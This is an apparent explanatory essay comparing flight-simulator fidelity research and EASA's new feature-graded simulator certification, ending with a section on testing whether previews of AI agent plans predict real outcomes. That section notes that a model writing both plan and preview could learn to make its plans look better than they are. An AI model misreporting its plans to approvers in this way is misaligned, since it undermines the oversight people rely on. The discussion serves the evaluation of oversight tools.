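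A regulator could reasonably let schools use VR to teach procedures while researchers run more of these comparisons, but any set number of hours it credited toward learning to handle an aircraft would be a guess.

### The Volpe Center's motion experiments

Researchers have studied motion more than any other simulator feature, partly because it is expensive. In 2008 the US Regional Airline Association said that a moving platform added 25% to the cost of renting a simulator. The association wanted regulators to allow more training without motion so that smaller airlines could afford more practice.

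The main argument for simulator motion is that it alerts pilots to *disturbances*, movements they did not cause. Motion only confirms what the pilot intended when the pilot starts a turn, but if an engine fails in cloud, a sideways lurch may be the first warning, and the inner ear detects it even if the pilot is looking elsewhere. Nineteen experts from industry, universities and the FAA agreed in 1996 that motion should help in such cases, but conceded that they lacked evidence that it improved training.

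The Volpe Center, a US Department of Transportation research centre, then ran a series of experiments for the FAA. *Flight Simulator Motion Literature Pertinent to Airline-Pilot Recurrent Training and Evaluation* (Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and Bellman, 2011) reviews them. In each of the first three, one group of pilots trained in a full flight simulator with the motion platform on, and another trained in the same simulator with the platform off. Both groups then flew with the motion on, as a stand-in for the aeroplane. The researchers did not tell the pilots what the study was about.

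| Pilots | Simulator | Main differences in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Regional airline captains | Level C turboprop | After an engine failure, the motion group held its speed better and the no-motion group swung slightly less from side to side |
| Experienced airline pilots | Level D Boeing 747-400, with improved motion | The no-motion group flew more accurate approaches; the motion group landed more softly but less precisely |
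| Pilots new to the aeroplane | Boeing 717-200 | The motion group held its speed better after an engine failure, with smaller control movements |

Motion had a good chance of helping in these exercises, which included engine failures during take-off in poor visibility. The second experiment added landings with a failed engine in shifting winds. Most of the differences between pilots trained with and without motion were tiny. In the first experiment, the difference in side-to-side swing was less than half a degree a second. An expert thought only one of the landing results might matter in practice. In that one, the pilots trained without motion did better, keeping closer to the radio beam marking the runway's centre line.

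Reaction times are the most informative result. During training in the 747 simulator, pilots with motion pressed the rudder pedal about 0.3 seconds sooner after an engine failure than pilots without it. The pilots who had trained without motion reacted just as quickly once they had it in the final test. Motion helped pilots notice the failure sooner, but they did not need to practise with it to get that benefit.

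This finding supports the case against motion more strongly for training than for testing. In a simulator without motion, an examiner sees a pilot react a little later than the pilot would in an aeroplane. That delay affects a fair test of skill differently from a practice session, but the same qualification level covers both.

*Simulator Fidelity*, by Bürki-Cohen, Boothe and colleagues, reports an engine-failure test with 16 pilots in the motion group and 18 in the other. With groups that small, a standard statistical test would reliably detect only a large difference, of about one standard deviation or more. The team also recorded nearly 80 measures across its experiments. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about four apparent differences among 80 unrelated measures, so a single result for or against motion deserves little weight. The stronger evidence is that the differences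 were mostly small and went in both directions.

### Average effects and the dispute over motion

De Winter, Dodou and Mulder combined 24 studies in a 2012 meta-analysis, *Training Effectiveness of Whole Body Flight Simulator Motion*. They expressed the benefit of motion as *d*, the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 or 0.3 is small and 0.8 is large. At 0.84, the average pilot trained with motion would do better than about 80% of pilots trained without it. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues give these results, from the version then in press:

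| Studies grouped by | Effect of motion (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Experienced pilots | −0.01 |
| Aeroplane tasks without disturbances | 0.07 |
| Aeroplane tasks with disturbances | 0.84 |
| Helicopter tasks | 0.86 |
| Final test in a real aircraft | 0.10 |
| Final test in a simulator with the same motion as in training | 1.19 |

The published paper found "no evidence that simulator motion improves flight performance in real aircraft", according to AVweb's *Simulator Training*. It also concluded that motion seemed important for beginners learning to handle disturbances or control an unstable aircraft. An earlier analysis of seven studies put the overall benefit of motion for aeroplane pilots at 0.16, which was not statistically significant.

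Bürki-Cohen and colleagues saw such results, together with their own, as a reason to let airlines use devices without a moving platform. The Air Line Pilots Association, the US pilots' union, rejected this in a 2007 paper and opposed any regular training or testing of airline pilots without motion. The disagreement is essentially about what the studies tested.

**Testing in another simulator.** The pilots' union objected that the Volpe experiments never tested pilots in an aeroplane. But this is unlikely to explain why Volpe found no benefit from motion. A test in a moving simulator should favour pilots who trained with the same motion, and in the meta-analysis such tests showed the largest benefits. Some of the benefit measured in simulators may, however, come from familiarity with that particular platform, which would weaken the case for motion.

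The small average effect in real aircraft, 0.10, is also weak evidence about how much motion helps in emergencies such as engine failures. Experimenters cannot safely create most emergencies in flight, so studies that test pilots in an aircraft may consist largely of ordinary manoeuvres, where motion helps least.

Someone who has flown an aeroplane for years already knows how it moves, so finding that simulator motion doesn't benefit experts does not show that it wouldn't benefit beginners. Volpe's third experiment partly addressed this objection by using pilots new to the aeroplane, as Bürki-Cohen and Go explained in *The Effect of Simulator Motion Cues on Initial Training of Airline Pilots*. But they were trained pilots learning another type of aeroplane, not people learning to fly.

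The union argued that experienced pilots also need motion because they seldom meet emergencies on ordinary flights. De Winter and colleagues similarly argued that automation leaves even experts with little practice at handling disturbances by hand. The concern is reasonable, but the experts in their analysis had mostly flown disturbance tasks and still gained no measurable benefit from motion.

The platform in the first Volpe experiment reproduced sideways acceleration weakly, and the team found much the same in nine other approved simulators. The result may therefore understate the benefit of good motion while describing quite well the simulators airlines were paying for. NASA engineers improved the sideways motion for the second experiment, but it still did not benefit training, although the union dismissed the engineers' criteria as subjective.

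Weak or badly delayed motion can also make transfer to the aircraft worse, as it did in experiments from 1979 and 2008 cited by AVweb. A study that compares motion with no motion may therefore average the effects of helpful and harmful cues. The FAA's one overall test of motion has no numerical tolerance, so two simulators at the same qualification level could give pilots different mixtures of these cues.

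The objection about the **choice of tasks** applies to many older studies but hardly to Volpe's, which concentrated on sudden disturbances. However, Volpe's experiments did not cover full stalls or upsets. The aeroplane can become harder to control in these, and the helicopter results suggest that motion would matter more when it does.

Even the helicopter result does not rule out training without motion. Fabbroni, Geluardi and colleagues taught student pilots to hover in a simulator that did not move, and the students' skills carried over to a highly realistic one that did. A beginner can evidently learn to hover without motion, although a group trained with it might have learned faster.

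Pilots prefer simulators that move (O'Malley, 2016), but their preference is weak evidence about training. In a Dutch study of crosswind landings, pilots reported feeling movement 86% of the time when there was no sideways or turning motion. In a 1976 experiment that AVweb describes, researchers randomly reversed the direction of the simulator's banking motion, and no participant noticed.

### NASA's studies of better motion

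Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center could test the complaint about poor motion directly because their Vertical Motion Simulator can travel about 18 metres up and down, far more than an ordinary training platform. Zaal, Schroeder and Chung trained pilots under several conditions: no motion, two versions of an ordinary six-legged platform's motion, and the Vertical Motion Simulator's full motion.

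Motion made a measurable difference in every task, but sometimes in the opposite direction from what the researchers had predicted. In some cases, the better version of ordinary motion gave pilots more useful training cues than the worse version. The researchers warned trainers not to oversimplify the effects of motion and suggested that new measurable criteria for motion could be worthwhile.

Other experiments at Ames separate the effects of particular cues. In *Effects of Motion Cues on the Training of Multi-Axis Manual Control Skills*, Zaal and Mobertz compared typical simulator motion with motion adjusted to suit a task in which pilots controlled roll and pitch together. In *Effects of False Tilt Cues on the Training of Manual Roll Control*, Zaal, Popovici and Zavala studied the misleading sensation of leaning that a tilting platform creates, using a simulated airliner close to a stall.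 Such experiments are more useful than another comparison of motion on and off, because a regulator could use them to decide which movements a simulator has to get right for a given exercise and which are better left out.

### Whether a higher level trains better

Volpe's fourth experiment came closest to comparing two classes of device. In *Transfer of Training from a Full Flight Simulator*, Sparko, Bürki-Cohen and Go (2010) examined whether smaller airlines, which often struggle to get time in a full simulator, could use a cheaper device. Pilots with little experience trained either in a full flight simulator of a small turboprop or in a fixed training device with a high-quality outside view, seats that moved slightly up and down, and loudspeakers under the floor that created vibration. Both groups then flew the full simulator.

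After an engine failure on take-off, the two groups controlled the aeroplane about equally well, and the pilots in the cheaper device had reacted just as fast during training. Slight movement in the seat seems to have given them enough warning. The full simulator had some advantage on the approach, where only the pilots trained in it improved significantly at following the radio beam to the runway in the final test. The researchers also lost most of their data on a harder landing because of technical problems. The results are good evidence that a well-equipped lower-level device can teach the response to an engine failure, but weaker evidence that it can replace the full simulator altogether.

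None of these experiments shows that training at Level D produces better pilots than training at Level C, or that Level C produces better pilots than Level B. The levels differ in several features, but the motion studies varied only motion. A pilot who gains nothing from a moving platform may still gain a great deal from an accurate model of how the aeroplane behaves near the runway. Pilots can also learn the wrong behaviour from a poor model, as the Airborne Express crew did when it learned a sinking, nose-high stall in its DC-8 simulator.

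The evidence allows firmer judgements about particular tasks. Cheap trainers save flying time in early private pilot training, and probably in instrument training. Experienced aeroplane pilots practising familiar emergencies have shown no consistent benefit from a moving platform, so requiring one for all their regular training is hard to justify on training grounds alone. The case for motion is stronger for beginners dealing with disturbances and for helicopter pilots, though the evidence comes largely from tests in simulators. Training for stalls and upsets needs an accurate model of the aircraft with or without motion, and it is still unclear how much motion adds.

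A European rule requires pilots to have three times as many flight hours before a course at Level C as before one at Level D. To test that rule, researchers would have to train similar pilots at each level and compare their first supervised flights in the real aeroplane.

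## Grading features separately instead of giving one level

A single level combines features that matter for different exercises. Under the European Commission's Regulation (EU) 2026/781, the certificate of a simulator newly qualified in the EU from 30 April 2028 will list a separate grade for each of 14 features instead of a type or level. This list is the device's *FSTD capability signature* (FCS).

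### Fourteen features and four grades

Seven of the features describe the aircraft. Four of these are flight deck layout and structure, flight control forces and hardware, flight control systems operation, and aircraft systems. The other three are performance and handling on the ground, in ground effect (low enough for the ground to change the airflow around the aircraft) and out of ground effect. Another four features are cues to the pilot's senses: sound, vibration, motion and the outside view. The last three describe the surroundings: navigation, atmosphere and weather, and operating sites and terrain.

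The grades run from none (N) through generic (G) and representative (R) to specific (S). For the aircraft features, sound and vibration, the certificate also names the aircraft the device simulates, and a higher grade requires a more precise name. A specific grade refers to one variant, such as the Boeing 737-800. A representative grade refers to a type, such as the Boeing 737, and a generic grade refers to a group, such as medium-weight twinjets. One device can therefore have the exact cockpit of a particular airliner and the handling of a typical one.

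"None" usually means a feature is missing or does not work. It can also apply to equipment the device has but does not need, as long as that equipment does not distract from the training.

Authorities will still test each new device against aircraft data and have pilots fly it, so the main change is in how they report the result. Two of the grades can still hide differences. If a simulator reproduces some aircraft systems better than others, the certificate shows the highest grade among them, with an asterisk. The grade for flight controls is reported the same way. To find out which systems fall short, a user must check the *equipment specification list*, a new document that records the device's equipment and capabilities. Showing the lowest grade would have been safer for anyone who reads only the certificate.

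### How the old levels translate

Much of European pilot licensing will still refer to types and levels, including the rule on zero flight time training. Point FCL.036 of the amended rules therefore contains an equivalence table. A new device can stand in for a Level C simulator, for example, if each of its 14 grades is at least as high as Level C's. These are the grades for five of the aeroplane standards:

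| Feature | FNPT II | FTD 2 | Level B standard | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight deck layout and structure | G | S | S | S | S |
| Flight control forces and hardware | G | R | R | S | S |
| Flight control systems operation | G | S | S | S | S |
| Aircraft systems | G | S | S | S | S |
| Handling on the ground | G | N | R | S | S |
| Handling in ground effect | G | G | R | S | S |
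| Handling out of ground effect | G | G | R | S | S |
| Sound | G | G | G | R | S |
| Vibration | N | N | R | R | S |
| Motion | N | N | R | S | S |
| Outside view | G | N | G | R | S |
| Navigation | R | S | S | S | S |
| Atmosphere and weather | G | N | G | S | S |
| Operating sites and terrain | G | N | G | S | S |

Levels C and D differ only in sound, vibration and outside view. They have the same grades for handling and motion, which may help explain why the FAA's task table treats them alike. An airline could also tell from a signature when a simulator had missed Level D only because of its sound, since every other feature would have a "specific" grade.

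The two simpler devices can't be ranked this way. An FTD 2 has higher grades than an FNPT II for the flight deck, both control features, aircraft systems and navigation. It has lower grades for ground handling, outside view, weather and terrain, and the same grades for the other five features. The FTD 2 closely copies one aircraft's cockpit, while the FNPT II gives a rougher impression of flying a typical aircraft with a view outside, so which is better depends on the exercise.

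Level A is missing from the table, and the Level B standard is included only because one licensing rule mentions it. Where a rule calls for a full flight simulator, a new device will have to match Level C or D, according to EASA's *Draft Annexes I, II, III, IV, V and VI*. Existing Level B simulators keep the full credit they have now. An old Level B simulator can therefore count as a full flight simulator when a new device with the same grades cannot, which gives its owner a good reason not to change its certificate.

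### Matching a device to a task

A pilot may use a device for an exercise only if it has the features and grades that the exercise needs. With the grades ranked N < G < R < S, the condition is:

device's grade for feature *i* ≥ required grade for feature *i*, for every *i* from 1 to 14.

A high grade for one feature cannot make up for a low grade for another. The user must also check the device's test tables and any restrictions on its certificate or equipment list.

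The required grades for type ratings come from EASA's guidance, which has two rows for each task. The "training" row gives the grades needed to introduce the task, and the "training to proficiency" row gives those needed to complete it. Holding, in which a pilot flies a repeated oval pattern while waiting for permission to continue, makes a good example. EASA's *Draft Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM)* (2025) required grades for eight features:

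| Feature | To introduce holding | To reach proficiency | FNPT II | FTD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight deck layout and structure | G | R | G | S |
| Flight control forces and hardware | G | R | G | R |
| Flight control systems operation | G | R | G | S |
| Aircraft systems | R | S | G | S |
| Handling out of ground effect | G | R | G | G |
| Sound | N | G | G | G |
| Navigation | R | S | R | S |
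| Atmosphere and weather | G | R | G | N |

Neither device is good enough even to introduce the task, because the FNPT II falls short on aircraft systems and the FTD 2 on weather, though each meets every other requirement at that stage. For proficiency, the FTD 2 falls short on handling and weather, and the FNPT II on everything except sound. A Level C simulator meets the requirements in both rows, but much of its expense is unnecessary here because holding needs no motion or outside view. A fixed device with the right systems, navigation, handling and weather could train a pilot to proficiency.

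EASA published this draft for information, before it had done quality control or incorporated comments from consultations in 2024. It issued the final guidance with *ED Decision 2026/006/R* (2026), and schools should use the grades in that version.

The draft was also stricter about Level C than the existing rules, which allow zero flight time training at that level. It required a specific outside view to bring a pilot to proficiency in normal take-offs or landings, and Level C has only a representative one. If the final guidance kept that requirement, a Level C simulator could not be used to finish take-off training in a course designed by the new method.

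### Starting from the task

In the new method, called *task-to-tool*, a training organisation starts with what the pilot has to learn, works out the grades needed, and then chooses a device. The method is optional and covers type ratings and airlines' recurrent training. EASA does not currently plan to extend it to other training, such as courses for a first licence.

The main attraction of a task-to-tool course is that it frees time in full flight simulators. A conventional type rating course for a two-pilot airliner includes at least 32 hours in simulators, at least 16 of them in a full flight simulator. A task-to-tool course can have fewer than 16 hours at that standard, according to AFM's trade news report *EASA’s 2028 FSTD Rules Create New Course-Design Options for ATOs* (2026). Each task must still end on a device that meets the proficiency row.

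*Opinion No 01/2025* (2025), in which EASA proposed the regulation, reports preliminary case studies suggesting that some organisations could cut their full flight simulator hours by up to 20% of current simulator training time. If the baseline is the 32-hour minimum, that would be a little over six hours per pilot. EASA expected the savings to offset some of the cost of redesigning courses but did not estimate that cost.

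The regulation still reserves some exercises for a full flight simulator, for training, testing or both. For airliners and complex high-performance aeroplanes, these include the engine failures on take-off, wind shear, collision-avoidance alerts and jammed-stabiliser landings that pilots are not allowed to practise in the real aeroplane. The others are recovery from stalls and from steep nose-high or nose-low attitudes, high-speed buffeting and other handling peculiarities, and landing with two engines out.

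Most of these involve violent or unfamiliar movement, so caution makes sense even though the research on motion is mixed. The requirement for the collision-avoidance alert is harder to explain, because the pilot mainly has to follow guidance on the instruments. EASA's draft allowed a device with a generic flight deck and no motion for introducing that exercise, but required specific motion and a specific outside view for proficiency.

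Operators of older business aircraft asked EASA to allow simpler devices for training on engine failures and upsets, since a suitable full flight simulator may not exist for their aircraft. EASA refused, saying that these exercises are critical to safety and should be done in a full flight simulator whenever one is available and accessible.

EASA took the same position on tests. Commenters suggested allowing skill tests and proficiency checks in any device with an appropriate signature, but EASA kept the requirement for a full flight simulator or its equivalent. Pilots in the Volpe Center's experiments reacted more slowly without motion, which gives some support for this distinction.

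### Existing devices

Owners can keep an existing simulator's current type and level. The regulation calls such a device a *legacy FSTD*. Schools can still use it in approved courses, but not in a task-to-tool course, where every device needs a signature.

An owner can apply for a signature at any time. For most devices qualified under reasonably recent standards, the authority can copy an *assigned* signature from a table without retesting the device. Older devices need an evaluation first. An FTD 1 always needs a full evaluation under the new standard, because the old one required only one system, instrument or piece of equipment specific to the aircraft, so no common set of grades would fit every FTD 1.

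Assigned signatures are cheap, but they add no information about the individual device. The grades reflect what the old standard required, so every Level C aeroplane simulator that qualifies for an assigned signature gets the same 14 grades, even if its owner has installed a far better visual system. An FTD 2 gets "none" for weather, but under EASA's draft, teaching the fuel system required at least generic weather. Even an FTD 2 that copies the fuel system exactly could therefore not be used to teach it in a task-to-tool course. If the device does simulate weather, the owner can pay for an evaluation and get a signature that includes it.

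Some devices hold two qualifications for the same aircraft type, and the authority can combine them by taking the higher grade for each feature. A device that is both an FTD 2 and an FNPT II would get its "specific" grade for aircraft systems from the first and its "generic" grade for weather from the second. The combined grades would be enough to introduce holding, although neither qualification is enough alone.

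Every owner, except those with basic instrument trainers (the EU has fewer than ten), must submit an equipment specification list for each certificate by 30 April 2029. EASA expects this to take about three to eight hours for each device. Authorities then have until 30 October 2029 to replace the old certificates. A Level D simulator without the extra stall and upset qualification will get the top grade, "specific", for all 14 features but will still have a "no UPRT" limit.

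### Touchscreens and extended reality

Current European standards do not allow a simulator whose cockpit is a set of touchscreens. The new standards do, because they grade the look and feel of the controls separately from how the systems behave. A touchscreen cockpit can earn a specific grade for the operation of its flight control systems, but only a generic or representative grade for its flight deck, because the top flight deck grade requires physical switches and levers.

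Grading features separately suits tasks that mainly involve understanding a system. In EASA's draft, proficiency with the fuel system required a grade of "specific" for aircraft systems but only "representative" for the flight deck, and no grade for control forces, motion or outside view.

The equivalence table also requires a device to have tactile hardware before it can stand in for one of the old types or levels, which keeps touchscreens out of most other training. Some commenters objected that this defeated the purpose of separate grades, since it forced the top standard for one feature on devices that otherwise needed only a generic grade. EASA answered in its *Summary of comments received during the development of the regulatory material* (2025) that it had written the condition to stop schools from using touchscreens to train beginners. It had not analysed what beginners need from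 a cockpit, because that was outside the scope of the project. The condition is crude, but it stops a grade developed for one group of pilots from earning training credit for another group.

*Extended reality* (XR) covers headsets that show a virtual world or mix it with the real one. European authorities have so far had to qualify XR devices under special conditions. The new certification standard includes EASA's principles for qualifying them, and they will get signatures like other devices. EASA rejected a request to classify virtual reality as a kind of FNPT because virtual reality is a technology, not a type of device. Devices already qualified under special conditions cannot have an assigned signature, so they will need a full evaluation.

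In Halldale's *Task to Tool*, a trade magazine article, TJ Moser of the headset maker Varjo lists cockpit familiarisation, checklists, visual manoeuvres and even upset recovery as suitable uses for headset devices. The first two are plausible, but the regulation reserves upset recovery in airliners for full flight simulators. The article also predicts that future assessments will put more weight on whether a device trains pilots effectively. That would be welcome, since good evidence on virtual reality is scarce, but the regulation does not require it. An authority can qualify a headset device by comparing it with the aircraft, without measuring how its users later fly.

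### Objections to the new system

EASA first proposed the signature in 2020. That version had 12 features, some of which overlapped, and would have given each new device both a signature and an old-style level. EASA received 1,488 comments and dropped the levels after commenters called the combination misleading.

EASA decided against grading two other features. Some commenters wanted a separate grade for malfunctions. EASA replied that a simulated fault already shows up in the aircraft systems and in the sound and vibration it causes, and that nobody would know what to expect from a device with specific systems and generic malfunctions. Others wanted a grade for simulated air traffic control. EASA left it out because type rating training does not require simulated air traffic control, though the new standard includes specifications for devices that have it.

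The most fundamental criticism was that modern training aims at competencies as well as tasks. A competency is an ability that pilots need in many situations, such as managing workload. Commenters argued that the competencies needed to master a task may vary considerably between aircraft types, especially when something goes wrong, so fixed grades for each task would not meet training needs. They wanted course designers to choose devices according to learning objectives.

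EASA replied that the two approaches are complementary. Instructors observe competencies while pilots carry out tasks, and the grades only establish whether a device can support each task. This is a fair answer for minimum standards, since if a session combines holding with an electrical failure, the designer can take, for each feature, the higher of the two required grades.

But a device can meet every grade and still make the session too easy, because the signature does not grade radio calls and interruptions, which are a large part of a pilot's workload. EASA itself seems to accept some limit to the task-based approach. In its guidance, it recommends a Level C or D simulator for the topics in evidence-based training, a form of recurrent training built around competencies.

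Stakeholders also questioned where the required grades came from. EASA said that training experts had graded each task independently, then compared their answers and discussed the differences. EASA reviewed the results, and training organisations and airlines helped it check the principles of course design. Having the experts work separately was sensible because it showed where they disagreed. But the process EASA described did not compare pilots who had trained at different grades, so the required grades are careful professional judgements about what should be sufficient.

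Those judgements could change considerably. The 2020 proposal required no motion for upset training. Commenters pointed out that simulator operators had just had to upgrade their devices to reproduce the buffeting before a stall. EASA agreed, and its 2025 draft required specific motion even to introduce the exercise. The draft required no motion to introduce ordinary take-offs, but representative motion for take-offs with an engine failure. That distinction fits the main argument for simulator motion, which Volpe's results do little to support.

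### The US position and the case for a single level

The FAA still qualifies simulators by level under Part 60. EASA says it is the first agency in the world to implement these elements of ICAO's Doc 9625, which recommends qualifying devices by feature and fidelity. Philip Adrian, who chaired the EASA group that developed task-to-tool and now runs the simulator company MPS, told Halldale that FAA interest was growing after joint discussions with EASA, airlines and manufacturers. That interest falls well short of a proposal to rewrite Part 60. For now, a manufacturer that wants the same headset device to earn credit in both the US and Europe must fit it into the existing US classes and obtain a European signature.

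A single level has the advantage of being understood across countries. An airline that rents simulators abroad can ask for Level D and know roughly what it will get. A regulator can write "Level C or higher" into a rule and expect regulators elsewhere to know what it means, even though they may apply different editions of the standard. Signatures will be harder to compare until more countries adopt them. Andrew Bell, who leads simulator inspections at the UK Civil Aviation Authority, expects the UK to follow a closely aligned approach once it completes its own rulemaking.

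A single level also saves work. Someone comparing two European devices will have to read 14 grades and an equipment list, and EASA warns that devices with the same grades may still differ in capability. This effort may bring little benefit for a beginners' course with a standard syllabus, and the equivalence table lets schools avoid most of it.

A single level is least useful for devices that are very good at some things and poor at others. Bell says that modern simulators without motion can often do far more than the rules give them credit for. For example, a device graded "specific" for everything except motion and vibration, and "none" for those two, would be equivalent to an FTD 2 and an FNPT II but not to Level B. Under the old labels, its excellent handling model would earn no extra credit. In a task-to-tool course, a school could use it for every task that needs neither motion nor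 vibration.

The US certificate lists the tasks a device is qualified for as well as its level, but the regulator matches the device to those tasks. Under task-to-tool, the training organisation does much of the matching, and it saves money whenever it concludes that a cheaper device is good enough. The authority that approves the course therefore has to check the organisation's analysis of each task as well as the grades on the certificate.

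## Testing whether a preview of an AI plan predicts the outcome

Aviation regulators compare a simulator with recorded flights, and a preview of an AI plan likewise needs to be compared with what happens when the plan is carried out. Someone has to save the preview, let the AI system carry out the plan, and check which predicted effects occurred. Researchers have begun to collect such pairs of predictions and outcomes, mainly for robots and for *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software. Most of the encouraging results are about predicting which of several systems performs best, but a person approving a plan needs to know what that particular plan will do.

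### Three ways to run a plan in advance

Suppose an agent proposes to remove duplicate customer records from a database, email the affected customers and publish a summary. The preview starts from the current state of the database, works through the proposed actions in order and lists their effects for the approver, such as 214 deleted records, 60 emails and one newly public file.

The most direct method uses a *sandbox*, a copy of the software with no connection to the live system. The agent's actions actually run there, so the sandbox usually reproduces the software's own behaviour correctly. It cannot reproduce customers' replies or another company's website, and it will mislead the approver if its data or permissions are out of date.

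For robots, engineers can use a physics simulator, which calculates movement and contact from 3D models. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) matched the simulated robot's position, cameras and table to the real ones, and generated a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. The simulated friction or lighting can still be slightly wrong, and either may affect the robot's behaviour.

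The third method uses a *world model*, which learns from examples to predict the next state from the current state and an action. For a web task, the model in *DynaWeb* (2026) takes the user's goal, a simplified text version of the page and the agent's action, then predicts the next page in the same form. *Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) predicts the next screen in Microsoft Office, first as a description of the changes and then as an image. World models for robots usually generate video. Longer previews can chain these predictions, starting each one from the last predicted state. A model can also forecast the whole course of a web task from one proposed action, as in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026).

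### Separating the planner from the approver

Often no person sees the preview. *RLVR-World* (2025) describes a web agent in which one model proposes several actions, a world model predicts the result of each, and a third model scores the predictions. The agent then takes the action with the highest score.

Showing previews to a human approver fits the *open agency model*, which Eric Drexler proposed in 2023. Drexler suggested dividing the work that a single goal-driven agent would otherwise do. Generative models produce a variety of plans on request, independent systems compare and criticise them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules. In a follow-up, *Role Architectures*, people choose between the plans, and AI systems help by evaluating and explaining the options.

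Previews are easier to test when the system that writes them is separate from the model that writes the plans. Evaluators can then test the preview system on plans from many sources, including plans they have deliberately made harmful. If one model writes both the plan and the preview, the same mistaken assumption can appear in each, and training that rewards approval could teach the model to write previews that make its plans look better than they are.

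Critics object that a planner capable of very hard tasks might itself be dangerous, and that evaluators might fail to recognise the harm in its plans. An accurate preview partly answers this objection, but it can reveal only harmful effects that occur within the environment and period it simulates.

### Pairing previews with real runs

As with a flight test, the record of a plan's real run needs enough detail for someone to recreate the run, including the starting state, the exact actions, the software versions and the permissions. The evaluator should store the preview before the plan runs, then compare it with the record effect by effect.

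A *hit* is an effect that the preview predicted and that happened. A *miss* happened without a prediction, and a *false alarm* is a predicted effect that did not happen. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, apply three standard measures to predictions of risk:

- accuracy = correct predictions ÷ all predictions
- precision = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)
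- recall = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

Accuracy includes the cases in which the preview correctly predicted that nothing would happen. For rare effects those cases dominate, as in this invented set of 1,000 paired runs:

| Effect | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correctly absent | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a file | 588 | 12 | 8 | 392 | 98.0% | 98.7% | 98% |
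| Sends a message outside the company | 90 | 10 | 20 | 880 | 97.0% | 81.8% | 90% |
| Changes someone's access rights | 8 | 12 | 3 | 977 | 98.5% | 72.7% | 40% |

The preview is most accurate on access rights, yet it misses 12 of the 20 real changes to them. Even recall would hide this problem if the three rows were pooled, because file changes are so common that overall recall is 95%. Europe now grades a simulator's features separately for much the same reason.

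The evaluator also has to decide how closely a prediction must match the record to count as a hit. Zhao and colleagues also use a measure that counts a hit when the two share at least one broken rule. That is fairly lenient, since a preview that identified only one of three broken rules would still score a hit. For an email, an approver might reasonably insist that both the recipient and the attachment be right.

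If approvers in real use reject every plan with an alarming preview, those plans never run, and nobody finds out which alarms were false. Evaluators therefore need to run some of the rejected plans in a setting where they can do no harm, or collect pairs of previews and outcomes before approvers start to rely on the previews.

Badithela and colleagues point out that a robot can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next from what looks like the same starting position. Repeating some of the real runs would show how much of the disagreement between preview and outcome comes from chance, which even an excellent preview could not remove.

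### Errors over a long plan

A preview can be good at single steps and still be unreliable over a whole plan. If it predicts each step correctly 98% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance that it predicts all 50 steps of a plan correctly is:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

If a preview is correct on 98% of steps and its errors are independent, it has an 82% chance of getting a 10-step plan entirely right and a 13% chance for a 100-step plan. To get a 50-step plan entirely right 95% of the time, it would need to be correct on about 99.9% of steps.

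The share of previews without errors depends heavily on whether errors are independent across steps. Suppose four-fifths of plans are routine and their previews contain no errors, while previews of the remaining fifth get 90% of steps right. Average accuracy per step is still 98%, but about 80% of 50-step previews now contain no error, while almost every preview of a difficult plan contains at least one. An approver would therefore want to know which kinds of plan are difficult, which the average does not show.

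Some errors also matter more than others. A wrong timestamp may change nothing, but a wrong account number at step 3 can make the next 47 predictions wrong. For these reasons, testing complete plans is safer than multiplying a per-step accuracy figure.

### What 300 previews without a miss can show

Suppose evaluators check 300 representative previews and find that none missed a serious effect. The true miss rate could still be above zero. To find the 95% upper bound, they look for the rate *p* at which a run of 300 clean previews would have only a 5% chance:

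(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01, or 1%.

The bound is about 3 divided by the number of clean previews, so 300 clean previews give a bound of about 1%. An organisation that approves 10,000 similar plans a year could therefore still have about 100 with a serious effect that the preview missed. A single miss among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean previews.

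This miss rate is a share of all previews, but most plans may have no serious effect to miss. If only 15 of the 300 plans had one, only those 15 provide evidence about recall. The preview caught all 15, but the same calculation with 15 in place of 300 gives an upper bound of 18% on the share of serious effects it misses. Evaluators should report both figures, and may need to add plans with serious effects to make the second figure useful.

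The bound also applies only to plans like those in the sample. Three hundred clean previews of calendar bookings are no evidence about previews of bank transfers, and a new version of the agent may write different kinds of plans.

### Predicting what software will do

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading language models on single steps under favourable conditions. Each model received the full state of a small software system, one command from an agent and the code the command would run. It had to predict the message the agent would get back and every change to the stored data. The researchers ran the code to get the right answers for 400 commands in 167 systems.

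The models predicted the resulting state correctly at least 99% of the time when a command changed nothing, but got the whole state right only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. Their accuracy ranged from 36% to 72% when the command made a single change, and no model exceeded 4% when it made five. Letting the models reason before answering made little difference. Five that did so scored between 19% and 25% on commands that changed the state.

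This standard is stricter than an approver needs. In about a quarter of the failures with three or more changes, the right answer included a value, such as a clock time, that a model could not have worked out from the code. But many of the errors were substantial. One command recorded that equipment had been returned and also added a log entry, but five of six models left out the log entry. Another model predicted that a command would fail because a task was already complete, although the state it had just received listed the task as in progress.

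For four of the models, between 50% and 64% of the wrong predictions with three or more changes still included exactly the right returned message. An approver who read only that message would see an ordinary success and would not know that the log entry was missing.

Since the researchers got their answers by running the code, a sandbox would have produced the right state in these cases. There is little reason to have a language model guess what a sandbox can calculate. World models are more useful for websites and other systems that nobody can copy, but there the evidence is often indirect. Guan and colleagues, for example, found that an agent made better choices when it could compare predicted Office screens. This shows that the predictions contained useful information, but an agent can choose well between two actions even if both predictions are partly wrong.

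Zhao and colleagues tested whether seven models could predict if a particular later action would break a safety rule. They gave the models the history of a task, a proposed action and, in some conditions, the full safety rules. They took the correct answers from recorded runs of office-style tasks, up to six actions ahead, and simulated household tasks, up to three. Overall accuracy often stayed fairly high even though the models missed many of the risky actions. Several models caught a much smaller share of risky actions after the first action, although the decline was not steady for every model. The study tested individual predictions, and it suggests that a preview's accuracy on the next step is a poor guide to its accuracy five steps later.

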